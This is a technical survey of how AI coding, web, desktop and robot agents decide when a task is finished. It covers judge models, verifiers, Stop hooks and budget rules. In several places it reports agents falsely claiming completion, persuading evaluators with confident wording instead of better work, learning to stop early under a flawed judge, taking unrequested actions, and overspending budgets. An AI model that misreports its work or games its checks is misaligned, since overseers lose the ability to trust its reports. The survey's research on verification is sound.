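OpenAI's Codex also has a `/goal` command, but there the working model decides when to stop. OpenAI's *Prompting* says that the goal text is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, and OpenAI's *Follow a goal* says that Codex stops when it is "confident" that it has reached the stopping condition. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI /goal* (2026), the harness inserts instructions between turns that tell the model to break the objective into testable parts, check each one against files, command output or test results, and not rely on indirect signs alone.

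Google's ADK and LangChain's LangGraph also allow a separate evaluator, but the news site VentureBeat reports that developers have to build the evaluator and the stopping logic themselves.

| Method | What decides | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Stop hook with a script | Fixed rules | Anything a program can read or run |
| Claude Code's /goal | A small second model | The conversation |
| Stop hook with an agent | A second model with tools | Files, code and command output |
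| Codex's /goal | The working model | The conversation, plus anything its tools can reach |

Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that the model doing the work is the worst judge of whether it is done. Some evidence supports this, since the models in Wang and colleagues' tests repeated their false reports of completion when asked again. But the model doing the work can run a missing test, which the evaluator in Claude Code's /goal can't do. Neither company's documentation gives error rates for its command.

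Self-assessment can produce good work. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that Codex's /goal found every bug the security company submitted to the developers of the Rust programming language, including two serious ones that they have since fixed. However, this result doesn't show whether Codex stopped at the right time.

### The Ralph Wiggum loop

In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Willison (2026) calls the Codex command OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop. The developer Geoffrey Huntley published this technique in July 2025 and named it after the *Simpsons* character Ralph Wiggum. The original was a single shell command that gave a coding agent a file of instructions, waited for the agent to exit, and restarted it with the same file. Each new run began with an empty conversation and continued from the files earlier runs left.

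The original loop had no stopping condition, so a person had to end it. In *A Brief History of Ralph*, Dex (2026) describes using such a loop to make a messy code base follow a written standard. After six hours the agent claimed to be finished, and Dex stopped the loop and sent the result to colleagues for review.

Anthropic's plugin for the technique, released in December 2025, added a completion phrase, such as "DONE" in Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*. Each time the agent tries to exit, a Stop hook sends the same prompt again, until the agent outputs the exact phrase or reaches an iteration limit. The plugin's documentation, *Ralph Wiggum Plugin*, calls the iteration limit the primary safety mechanism. That is the right priority, because the phrase is only the working model's claim that it has finished. Claude Code's /goal replaces the phrase with a second model's verdict.

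Dex argues that the plugin misses the main point of the technique, which is to divide the work into small pieces with a separate conversation for each, not to run forever.

### What the evaluator can't see

The evaluator in Claude Code's /goal runs no commands and opens no files. Its verdict, like the agent's own decision to stop, is based only on the record of the run. It can catch mistakes in reading that record, such as an overlooked requirement or a failed test that the agent's closing message doesn't mention. But if a tool reports success after saving only half a form, the evaluator gets the same false report as the agent.

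Anthropic therefore advises users to write conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate. A good condition specifies one measurable end state, a way to prove it, and anything that must not change, such as "no other test file is modified". An agent can change a file through a shell command whose output doesn't mention the file, so the user should also ask for a list of changed files at the end. Test results can also be out of date, as when a test ran in turn 3 and the agent edited the code in turn 5. Advani found that confident closing language can sway a model that judges from a transcript.

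A Stop hook that uses an agent removes part of this limit, because the second agent can search the code, read files and run commands for up to 50 turns before it decides. The evaluator in Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator harness had similar access because it used the running application. This access can help a lot, as it did for Fei and colleagues' judge of research agents.

Tools don't guarantee a correct verdict, however. The evaluator in StateAct could inspect the saved files, but it still passed most of the imperfect results. Agent hooks also time out after 60 seconds by default, which is too short for many test suites, and they can't return "impossible". Anthropic labels them experimental and recommends scripts for production use.

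### Twenty checks on unfinished work

An evaluator that runs after every turn has many opportunities to make a mistake, and a single false accept ends the run. If it passes unfinished work with probability $a$ at each check, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false accept in $n$ checks is

$$1-(1-a)^n.$$

If an evaluator has an $a = 5\%$ chance of passing unfinished work at each of $n = 20$ independent checks, the chance that it does so at least once is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, the evaluator could pass unfinished work in at most about 0.26% of checks.

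The evaluator's errors are unlikely to be independent across checks, because the same model reads much of the same conversation each time. If they were completely dependent, the evaluator might misjudge the same 5% of tasks at every check and never misjudge the rest, and the chance of a false accept would be 5% however many checks there were.

A case between these extremes is more realistic. Suppose the evaluator passes unfinished work half the time on one task in ten and never on the rest. The average error rate is still 5% per check. Over 20 checks, the chance of a false accept is about 10% across all tasks, but a false accept is almost certain on the difficult ones.

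Requiring two acceptances means asking the evaluator twice at each check and stopping only if it accepts both times. This helps enormously if the errors are independent and hardly at all if they depend on the task:

| Evaluator's errors | Chance of a false accept in 20 checks, one acceptance required | Two acceptances required |
|---|---|---|
| Independent at every check | 64% | 5% |
| Concentrated in one task in ten | 10% | 10% |
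| Identical at every check of the same task | 5% | 5% |

The second acceptance should therefore rest on different evidence, such as a fresh test run, and preferably come from a different model. Requiring two acceptances also means rejecting more finished work. If each evaluation independently rejects finished work 10% of the time, the rejection rate rises to 19%.

These calculations assume that the error rate stays constant during a run, but feedback may increase it. Each "not yet met" reason gives the agent information about what the evaluator will accept, and the agent may respond with a more convincing message instead of better work. If the rate were 5% for the first ten checks and 10% for the next ten, and errors were independent, the chance of at least one false accept would be 79%.

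### Training a judge: SWE-Critix

A false-accept rate of 5% would be very good for a small model that judges code from transcripts. *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 43,445 transcripts in which a coding agent had tried to resolve a software issue and submitted a patch. The model read each transcript and judged whether the agent had succeeded, and the study used unit tests to check those judgments.

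Before any special training, the judge rejected only 51 of the 14,704 failed runs, accepted 12,555, and gave no usable verdict on the rest. If it had been the only check in a loop, at least 85% of the failed runs would have been accepted as successes.

Hu and Chong then trained the judge in two stages. In the first, GPT-5.5 compared successful and failed attempts at the same issue and explained what had made the difference, and the judge learned from 10,390 of these explained examples. In the second, they used reinforcement learning on a much larger set without explanations. The judge received a reward of +1 for a verdict that agreed with the unit tests and −1 for any other answer.

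| Judge | Accuracy | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that accepts everything | 66% | 100% | 0% |
| Untrained model | 57% | 85% | 0.3% |
| After supervised training | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to these results because two-thirds of the runs had succeeded, so a rule that accepts every run would be right two-thirds of the time. After supervised training, the judge was no more accurate than that rule, but it was far more useful because it caught most of the failures. Reinforcement learning mainly reduced the number of successful runs it rejected.

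Even the final judge accepted 36% of failed runs. On one of the three collections of issues in the test set, it was 62% accurate, whereas accepting every run would have been 68% accurate. All the runs came from one agent model in one harness, and Hu and Chong did not compare their judge with leading commercial models, which may do considerably better.

The 36% may not apply to a loop like /goal either, because every run in the test ended with a submitted patch, and work that is obviously half done is probably easier to reject. A developer who cares most about false accepts could change the reward, which penalises false accepts and false rejects equally.

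### When a second model is worth its cost

Let $u$ be the share of proposed stops at which the work is unfinished, $a$ the evaluator's false-accept rate and $b$ its false-reject rate. A rejection of unfinished work leads to a repair with probability $k$, and a repair is worth $V$ after the cost of the extra turns. If each check costs $c$ and each unnecessary return to work costs $d$, and failed repairs cost little, the evaluator is worth using when

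$$u\,(1-a)\,k\,V > c + (1-u)\,b\,d.$$

In Hu and Chong's data, the final judge would have sent back about 32 of every 100 runs, of which 22 had failed, and accepted 68, of which 56 had succeeded. Sending runs back looks worthwhile if the agent can usually repair the work, but Hu and Chong leave that question to future work. The untrained judge would have correctly sent back only about one run in 850.

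Anthropic describes the evaluator's token cost as typically negligible next to the main agent's. Unnecessary turns by the main agent cost more than the evaluator's checks, and they can damage finished work.

A second model is most useful when the evidence is in the conversation but no single command can check whether the task is finished. One of Anthropic's examples is a changelog that must have an entry for every code change merged that week. The agent can list the changes and the entries, and the evaluator can match them even if the wording differs. If a script can test the whole condition, a second model adds delay and another source of error. Brownell recommends such loops for migrations, broken test suites and backlogs, but would leave work that needs design judgement to a person.

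A loop may never end if the evaluator keeps rejecting finished work. This can happen when the condition requires evidence that the agent can't display, such as the state of a system it has no access to. The "impossible" verdict can end such a run, but only if the evaluator recognises the problem. In Codex, the working model also decides whether a goal is blocked. According to a copy of its tool instructions on the developer site CSDN, it may mark a goal as blocked only after the same obstacle has recurred in at least three consecutive turns.

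Claude Code also overrides a Stop hook that has blocked eight times in a row without a tool call in between. This ends the loop when an agent only argues with the evaluator. An agent that pointlessly reruns the same test every turn would not trigger the override, because each run is a tool call.

For scripts, Anthropic suggests checking whether the hook has already sent the agent back to work and, if so, letting the agent stop. This prevents an endless loop, but the agent's second attempt to stop then succeeds without a test. A script can avoid both problems by counting its rejections and testing each attempt until it reaches a fixed limit, provided it reports the run as unfinished if it hits that limit.

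## Success detectors for robots, websites and desktop computers

An evaluator that reads only text is of little use when the evidence is visual. Often no ready-made program can check whether a robot has hung a mug on a rack or a web agent has filled a shopping cart. Developers can write a script to check each task, as they did for the 369 desktop tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, but Sumyk and Kosovan (2025), in *Are We Done Yet?*, point out that small changes to an interface can break such scripts.

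The decisive moment can also be brief. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes a robot that had to put an apple in a bowl. The apple fell from the gripper about 63 seconds into the recording, and the bowl stayed empty in every later frame. Google's open model Gemma-4-31B nevertheless judged the attempt a success and wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. The last frame would have been enough to judge this attempt correctly, but it isn't enough in other tasks, where evidence such as a confirmation message can vanish after a second.

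In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), Du and colleagues trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to answer whether the robot or person in a video had done the task. In 2024, Pan and colleagues used similar models to judge web and phone agents, and showed that the verdicts could also improve the agents. Judges of this period typically gave a verdict in a single model call, from one or more screenshots. On a 2025 benchmark of 1,302 expert-labelled web runs, no such judge was right about more than 70% of the runs it accepted as successful.

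More elaborate procedures have since replaced the single model call. Current verifiers for web and desktop agents write criteria for the task, search the run for evidence on each one, and sometimes inspect the computer itself. For robots, general vision-language models judge whole attempts, and small specially trained models decide when to switch from one movement skill to the next.

### How a web verifier reaches a verdict

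Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a system they call the Universal Verifier. One of their example tasks is to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The verifier works through the finished run roughly as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, without seeing the run. The criteria here are to identify the product, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to the point that needs the user's approval. In early versions one call both wrote and scored the rubric, and the model tailored the criteria to what the agent had done.
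2. The model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
3. For each criterion, the verifier keeps the few most relevant screenshots and extracts what they show. Pages with the magazine's ranking count towards the first criterion, and pages from the checkout towards the third.
4. The model scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's text and actions and then with the screenshots. Differences between the two passes help expose invented claims. If the agent's account contradicts a screenshot, the screenshot takes precedence.
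5. A separate pass looks for side effects that the rubric didn't anticipate. In another task, the user only wanted to compare shipping costs, and the agent put the product in the cart.
6. The verifier gives one score for the process and another for the outcome.

The process score is the usual weighted share of rubric points, except that it counts only the criteria that apply. For example, a user asks what a window seat costs on a direct flight from Singapore to Langkawi. The agent gets 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for finding that direct flights exist, and 1 of 4 for reporting the price, for a total of 10 out of 13. If there were no direct flights, the verifier would leave out the price criterion.

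The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise. The process and outcome scores differ most clearly when something outside the agent's control blocks it. An agent that meets a login wall without a password, and reports this, gets full marks for process and zero for outcome. A harness could use this difference to decide what to do next. A poor process score is a reason to send the agent back to work, but a blocked agent should probably stop and report that it failed.

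Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement during development to better rubrics. Early rubrics included requirements that were not in the task. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest highly rated hotel in Jakarta and give the name and address of the closest coffee shop. The old rubric also required the hotel's own address and the price of the stay. The run scored 2 out of 8 under that rubric and 9 out of 9 under the new one.

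### Agreement with people

CUAVerifierBench, the benchmark that Rosset and colleagues built to test verifiers, contains two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. Microsoft's own annotators labelled 140 runs, and the company Browserbase organised the labelling of 106 others. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Zero means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The table compares outcome verdicts on the 140 runs with those of two older judges, each tested with its original model and with the newer one that the Universal Verifier uses.

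| Verifier | Model | False accepts | False rejects | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

The newer model made the older judges much stricter, so they wrongly accepted fewer runs and wrongly rejected more. With the same model, the Universal Verifier made fewer errors of both kinds than either judge, which supports the claim that its design matters. But the researchers also used these 140 runs while developing the verifier, so the 1% is probably optimistic.

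On the Browserbase runs, the verifier had a false-accept rate of 8%, a false-reject rate of 31% and a κ of 0.58, measured against labels that annotators gave after seeing its verdict and reasoning. Rosset and colleagues conclude that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. But against the annotators' earlier, independent labels, its κ was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two annotators, and its false-reject rate was 62%, which makes it clearly worse than a second person.

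The later labels may still be the more accurate ones. Of the 34 outcome verdicts that annotators changed, 31 went from success to failure, and some of the reasons are convincing. One agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the filters correctly but chose a car when a cheaper one was visible in the list, and the annotator had missed the mistake. Human labels from other projects have similar faults. An expert on the team rejected 8 of 30 web runs that an earlier benchmark's annotators had marked as successes. But people who see a confident argument may also defer to it, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

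Either way, the verifier's errors are mostly false rejections. If it were used to decide when to stop, it would seldom end a run too early, but it would make the agent keep working in between a third and three-fifths of runs where the task was already finished.

### Reading files and databases after the run

A screenshot of an edited document doesn't show whether the agent saved it. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that can read files, query an application's database or take a new screenshot. After the agent stops, the verifier explores the machine to learn which applications and folders exist, writes a list of requirements, and chooses checks for each one.

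Rules then turn the findings into a verdict. The agent's claim that it has finished can suggest where to look, but it doesn't count as evidence that a requirement is met. On a live machine, the verifier marks a requirement as met after one check of lasting state, such as a file, confirms it, and as unmet only after separate checks refute it. If no essential requirement has failed but at least one remains unresolved, the verifier gives no verdict.

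In one Android task, the user wanted one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. An automatically generated test script and a model that saw the final screenshot both passed the run, while VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store. In another run, the script and the model both rejected a playlist, even though the media app's database showed that the agent had put it in the right order.

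Sun and colleagues compared the three methods on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard). The benchmarks' own checkers supplied the reference labels, and runs without a verdict count as rejected.

| Tasks | Method | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Acceptances that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Final screenshot | 69.7% | 15.4% | 79.3% |
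| AndroidWorld | Generated script | 84.8% | 16.9% | 77.8% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 87.9% | 7.7% | 90.6% |
| OSWorld | Final screenshot | 75.0% | 27.9% | 68.2% |
| OSWorld | Generated script | 78.1% | 25.9% | 70.6% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 71.3% | 13.9% | 80.3% |
| ScienceBoard | Final screenshot | 60.0% | 24.8% | 42.9% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated script | 72.5% | 21.7% | 50.9% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 60.0% | 5.4% | 77.4% |

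VeriCUA's error rate on OSWorld is probably overstated. Sun and colleagues found that about 18 of its 28 false accepts there were runs that the official checker had wrongly marked as failures.

Access to files and databases mainly let VeriCUA confirm finished work that it would otherwise have left undecided. On AndroidWorld, a version that could inspect only the screen reached a verdict on 45% of runs and accepted 58% of the successful ones. With file and database reads, these figures rose to 82% and 88%. Both versions wrongly accepted three failed runs, so VeriCUA's evidence requirement probably explains more of the low false-accept rate than file access does.

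The advantage is smaller when only a recording is available. On a set of 284 recorded runs chosen for their difficulty, VeriCUA was right 70.4% of the time, and a single call to the stronger model Claude Opus 4.8 was right 69.7% of the time. VeriCUA ran on Gemini 3 Flash, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, but it suggests that a better model can replace much of the procedure. Inspecting a live Android phone took 97 seconds and about 39,000 tokens per run, which is acceptable when an agent proposes to stop but far too slow after every tap.

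### Returning the verdict to the agent

Verdicts can improve an agent's work even when the judge is mediocre. Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 1,260 tasks for 42 built-in Mac applications and had three agents attempt them. A vision-language model then judged from the task and the final screenshot whether the agent had finished. If the model judged the task unfinished, the agent received the reason and continued from the current screen.

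The five judges were right between 52% and 73% of the time, depending on the judge and the agent. After one retry, the agents' success rates rose by an average of 27% in relative terms, which would take an agent from 40% to about 51%. The weakest agents gained most. However, the baseline was a single attempt, so some of the gain may have come from the second try and not from the judge's reasons. Testing agents that were told only to "try again" would show how much.

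### Judging a robot's attempt

Robots need an outside judge partly because the model that controls the arm can miss its own failures. *ReViP* (2026) describes policies (models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements) that behave as if they had finished despite visible signs of failure. The paper attributes this to the policies relying too much on the arm's readings of its own position. An arm that completes the usual motion after dropping an object can produce much the same readings as one that still holds it.

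Outside judges make many errors too. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 detectors on FailBench, a collection of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. Guessing scores 50%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%. Detectors did well when they could see that an object had moved to the right place, but poorly when success depended on contact. On a set of assembly tasks, such as inserting parts into a board, none scored above 60%.

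One source of these errors is visible in Gemma's written reasoning, which often identified the doubtful point and then accepted the attempt anyway. When a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer, Gemma wrote that it might be in the drawer or just outside it, then reported success without settling which. More reasoning doesn't seem to fix this, since Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones. Cropping the pictures to the relevant region raised Gemini's score slightly, by 2.3 percentage points.

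All five detectors trained to recognise robot failures did worse on FailBench than the general models they were built from, although two of the differences were tiny. One of the detectors, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in its original test were failures, so a detector that rejected every attempt would have done almost as well. On a balanced sample of the same data, RoboFAC-7B rejected all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes.

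Training can make a success detector accurate on the types of robot in its training data. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 52,598 episode records. On new episodes from a type of robot in that data, the model's balanced accuracy was 95.2%. On robots and laboratories absent from the data, its AUROC was 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 it had before this training. A company with one kind of robot may therefore gain a lot from training its own detector, but accuracy published for a different robot is a poor guide to how well a detector will work on the company's own.

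### Ending one skill and starting the next

A detector inside a robot's control loop has a narrower job than a judge of whole attempts. It must recognise the end of one skill, such as uncovering a block, so that the next can start. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve*, built a harness called Orchestra that does this in a repeating cycle:

1. A language model divides the instruction into ordered subtasks before the robot moves.
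2. The policy proposes a short sequence of movements for the current subtask. At the same time, a separate evaluator looks at recent camera frames and places the subtask's progress in one of 11 categories.
3. If the evaluator chooses any category but the last, the robot carries out the movements, and the cycle repeats.
4. If it chooses the last category, the harness discards the proposed movements, records the subtask as complete and clears the visual history. It then locates the objects for the next subtask, because the robot may have moved them.

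The evaluator learned from demonstrations whose frames carry labels based on elapsed time, with the last category covering the final eleventh of each subtask. Wen and colleagues compared its switches with the simulator's own completion signal in 500 cases:

| What triggers the switch | On time | Too early | Wrong switch at a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator with six recent frames | 96.6% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
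| Evaluator with the current frame only | 77.0% | 12.8% | 10.2% |
| Classifier trained only on done or not done | 55.4% | 1.2% | 43.4% |

The extra frames show movement, which a single picture can't. For example, they help the evaluator detect that the robot has just lifted a cover away.

Mistimed switches did little harm in practice. Across five kinds of task, the robot completed an average of 7.35 consecutive subtasks with the learned evaluator and 7.37 with the simulator's exact signal. Many early switches presumably came only moments too soon. If every mistimed switch had ruined the sequence, 96.6% would have been too low for long tasks, because with independent errors all 18 switches in the longest task would be on time only about 54% of the time. In the hardest task, the robot managed only about 2 of 10 pickups even with perfect switching, so its main problem there was grasping rather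 than knowing when to stop.

These results come from simulation, using skills that the evaluator was trained on, and simulator checkers also have defects. On a real robot, Wen and colleagues measured completed subtasks but not the timing of the switches.

Other systems leave the decision to a general model. In *Cortex* (2026), the high-level model that chooses skills also uses the camera views to decide whether to continue the current subtask or move on. *MobiAgent* (2026) uses a separate critic that recommends going to the next subtask, retrying, or making a new plan. It instructs the critic not to treat touching a control as proof of completion, a sensible precaution against false accepts, and not to require movements that belong to the next skill, a sensible precaution against false rejects.

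A robot may be unable to continue even after a correct exit signal. *Don't Drop the BATON* (2026) points out that a skill can succeed but leave the robot in a state that the next skill can't start from. A firm grip on the wrong end of a tool would presumably be an example. The paper's harness therefore checks the wrist camera's view before it starts a skill.

Speed also limits the choice of detector. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared models on a related task, choosing between two proposed movements. Each decision cycle took about 7.4 seconds with GPT-6 as the judge and 0.7 seconds with a small trained model. Pausing a robot for seven seconds between short movements is impractical, which favours using small evaluators during the task and larger ones at the end.

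### What an acceptance is worth

As with patches that pass an agent's own tests, the share of a detector's acceptances that are correct depends on how often agents succeed as well as on the detector's error rates. If 300 of 1,000 runs succeed, a detector that accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures will accept 270 successes and 70 failures, so 79% of its acceptances are correct. If only 50 runs succeed, the same detector will accept 45 successes and 95 failures, so only 32% are correct.

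The final-screenshot judge in Sun and colleagues' experiments shows the same effect. Of the runs it accepted, 68% had actually succeeded on OSWorld and 43% on ScienceBoard. The success rates across all runs were 44% and 24%. If 44% of the ScienceBoard runs had succeeded and the judge's error rates there had stayed the same, 66% of the runs it accepted would have been successes, so the lower success rate accounts for nearly all of the drop.

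When success is rare, small differences in the false-accept rate matter a lot. The next table shows the same calculation for the worked example and for the Universal Verifier's three sets of error rates.

| Detector | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Right if 30% of runs succeed | Right if 5% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 10% | 79% | 32% |
| Universal Verifier, Microsoft's labels | 68% | 1% | 97% | 78% |
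| Universal Verifier, Browserbase labels after seeing the verdict | 69% | 8% | 79% | 31% |
| Universal Verifier, independent Browserbase labels | 38% | 5% | 77% | 29% |

On hard tasks, whether a detector's false-accept rate is 1% or 8% determines whether most of the attempts it accepts are successes or failures.

This is another reason not to run a detector after every step when using it to decide when to stop. If an agent needs 20 steps and finishes at the last one, the task is finished in only 5% of the states the detector checks. A harness can raise that share by waiting until the agent claims to be done, but the remaining failures are then harder to recognise. VeriCUA accepted 5 to 14% of all failed runs, but about 20% of those in which the agent had falsely reported completion.

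In the worked example, where 5% of attempts succeed, requiring a second detector with independent errors to accept too would raise the share of acceptances that are correct from 32% to 81%. Combining real detectors helps much less when they use the same pictures. On FailBench, a majority vote of the three best models scored 78%, compared with 76% for the best model alone.

The same problem is worse in training, where developers often use the runs a detector accepts as examples for the next version of an agent, or use its verdicts as rewards. If 5% of runs succeed, about two-thirds of the runs accepted by the detector in the worked example are failures. The labels are therefore worst on the hardest tasks, where developers most need new examples. Robot recordings can also be mislabelled. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026), 397 of 1,000 simulated episodes flagged as successes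 were failures, although that rate reflects the study's particular conditions.

A developer who is collecting training data can use a very strict detector. If 5% of runs succeed, and the detector accepts only 40% of successes and 1% of failures, 68% of the runs it accepts would be successes, more than twice the figure for the worked example. The drawback is that it would discard many successful runs and may bias the data towards successes that are easy to see. The same detector would make a poor stopping rule, since the agent would keep working in 60% of the runs where it had already finished the task.

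More data doesn't remove errors that follow a pattern. Gemma judged an attempt successful when the robot had carried a bolt to its hole but turned it only halfway. A robot rewarded by such a judge could learn to stop there every time.

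## Step limits, token budgets and giving up

A run can also end because the agent has used up its budget of steps, tokens, tool calls, time or money. But a budget can change when an agent stops long before it reaches the limit, depending on how the developer uses it:

- The harness can enforce a limit by counting and then ending the run. This always works, even if the agent doesn't know about the limit, but it may cut off a run one step before success.
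- The harness can tell the agent how much it may spend and how much is left. The agent can then plan, but nothing forces it to comply.
- A developer can train the agent on many different budgets and reward it for finishing within them.

Telling an agent its budget often doesn't keep it from overspending. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave every tool a price and told agents after each call what they had spent. Strong models still frequently overspent because they retried failed calls and explored dead ends. More advanced reasoning models stuck to the budget better, but were so cautious that they solved far fewer tasks than it allowed.

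One approach uses a program that estimates what the agent's current plan will cost and blocks a paid call if the plan looks too expensive. The estimate allows for retries by dividing the price of a call by the chance that it works. A $0.10 search that works one time in four therefore counts as $0.40, more than a reliable $0.30 database query.

### What happens at the limit

When the budget runs out, the harness can discard the run, keep its current state or force an answer. Liu and colleagues in effect discard it, giving a run that exceeds its budget a score of zero even if its answer is right. This makes sense for measuring whether agents respect a budget, but a user who has already paid for the run would rather have the answer.

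Keeping the current state preserves any work the agent has done, which counts toward VIGIL's score for goals reached. The approach is riskier for tasks like database migrations, where a half-finished change can be worse than none.

A forced answer gives the user something to work with, but it can make a failure look like a success, because the agent has to give an answer it might otherwise have withheld. The harness should therefore tell the user that the answer was forced.

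### When one more step is worth its cost

An ideal agent would stop when another step was no longer worth its cost. Let $V$ be the value of a correct result, $c$ the cost of the next step, and $p$ the chance that the current result is correct. Let $r$ be the chance that the result is wrong now and the step repairs it, and $b$ the chance that it is correct now and the step breaks it. Stopping now is worth $pV$ on average, and stopping after one more step is worth $(p + r - b)V - c$. The agent should therefore continue when

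$$(r - b)\,V > c.$$

If success is worth $20 and a step costs $0.15, the net chance of improvement must exceed 0.15/20, or 0.75%.

Another step is worth less when the current result is more likely to be correct. Suppose a step repairs 10% of wrong results and breaks 1% of correct ones. If the current result has a 50% chance of being correct, the step adds a net 4.5 percentage points to that chance, and the agent should continue. At 90%, it adds only 0.1 points, and the agent should stop. With the prices above, the break-even point is about 84%, so the agent should stop even though its work still has about a 16% chance of being wrong.

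*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) proposes a rule of this form for agents that repeatedly check and repair their work. The rule is based only on the next step, so it can make an agent stop too early. Suppose three steps at $0.15 each together have a 10% chance of repairing the result, but the first two achieve nothing without the third. Under the rule, the agent stops immediately, although spending $0.45 for an expected gain of $2 is worthwhile.

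*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) avoids this by working backwards from the last permitted step. If $g(x)$ is the payoff from stopping in state $x$, the value of being in that state at step $k$ is

$$J_k(x) = \max\{\,g(x),\ \mathbb{E}[J_{k+1}(x')] - c\,\},$$

where $x'$ is the state after another step. The agent stops when the first term is at least as large as the second. A step can also be worth taking for what it reveals. As *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) points out, a one-step rule ignores the value of evidence that would improve later decisions.

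Agents can't calculate any of this directly, because users rarely state what success is worth and the agent sees whether its checks pass, not whether its work is correct. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* describes how the share of work that passes verification can keep rising after the share that is valid has started to fall. An agent that relied on those checks would continue while its repairs made the work worse.

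Agents also misjudge how much work remains. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues recorded runs by five models on puzzles, search questions, software issues and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run, pausing at every turn to ask the same model whether it could finish within the budget and, if so, how much more it would need. The models underestimated more often than they overestimated in all 20 combinations of model and environment. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

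Ending runs when the model predicted failure saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but it lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If a success is worth $20, the lower success rate costs an average of $0.32 to $0.84 per run. Saving a few thousand tokens would rarely justify that cost, but stopping a hopeless run that would have taken hours easily could.

### Judging a source useless and still using it

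An agent may judge its situation correctly and still not act on that judgement. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool, a limit of eight actions, and questions that require facts from two paragraphs. In some runs the tool returned paragraphs about unrelated subjects, either throughout or only for a while. After each result, the researchers asked the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful.

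When the tool failed throughout, the agents called its results useless 97 to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one unprompted. When the harness forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 (40%) right.

The basic prompt did not include the action limit or the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search might have been reasonable. Zhang and colleagues therefore told the agents both facts and added a counter. Three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then usually answered, but mostly on the last permitted action. Doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth without improving their success. The larger Qwen3-32B answered only one step later with the doubled budget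 but made 46% more tool calls, also without any gain in success.

Waiting for the deadline is harmless if calls carry no penalty. With the original budget, stating the limit produced about as many correct answers as a better stopping rule did for several models, so success rates alone don't reveal the waiting. Telling agents that they could answer from memory led to stopping too early instead. When told this, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any real result on 55% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures.

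Enforcing a stopping rule in the harness worked. Once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the harness allowed it only to answer. When a tool failed throughout, the rule raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 40% to 51%, but the model's gain across all conditions was not statistically significant. Putting the same rule in the prompt was only partly effective.

The threshold of five suited this experiment because every tool that recovered in the main tests did so after at most three failures. If a real search engine took longer to recover, the rule could make the agent give up just before the useful result, so developers would have to choose the threshold for each source.

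### Search agents that ration their calls

A harness can also control how an agent spends its remaining budget. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, describe the Budget-Aware Value Tree, a method for answering questions that take several searches. It explores several lines of enquiry as branches of a tree:

1. The model proposes a next action from one branch, and the harness runs it and records the result as a new branch.
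2. The same model, now prompted as a critic, scores how much the latest action added. Li and colleagues ask for this change because models tend to be overconfident when they score a whole line of reasoning.
3. If the branch's total value reaches a threshold, the model writes an answer. If the action added nothing, the model tries a different direction, and otherwise it continues along the branch.
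4. The harness chooses the next branch at random, with probabilities that depend on the remaining budget.
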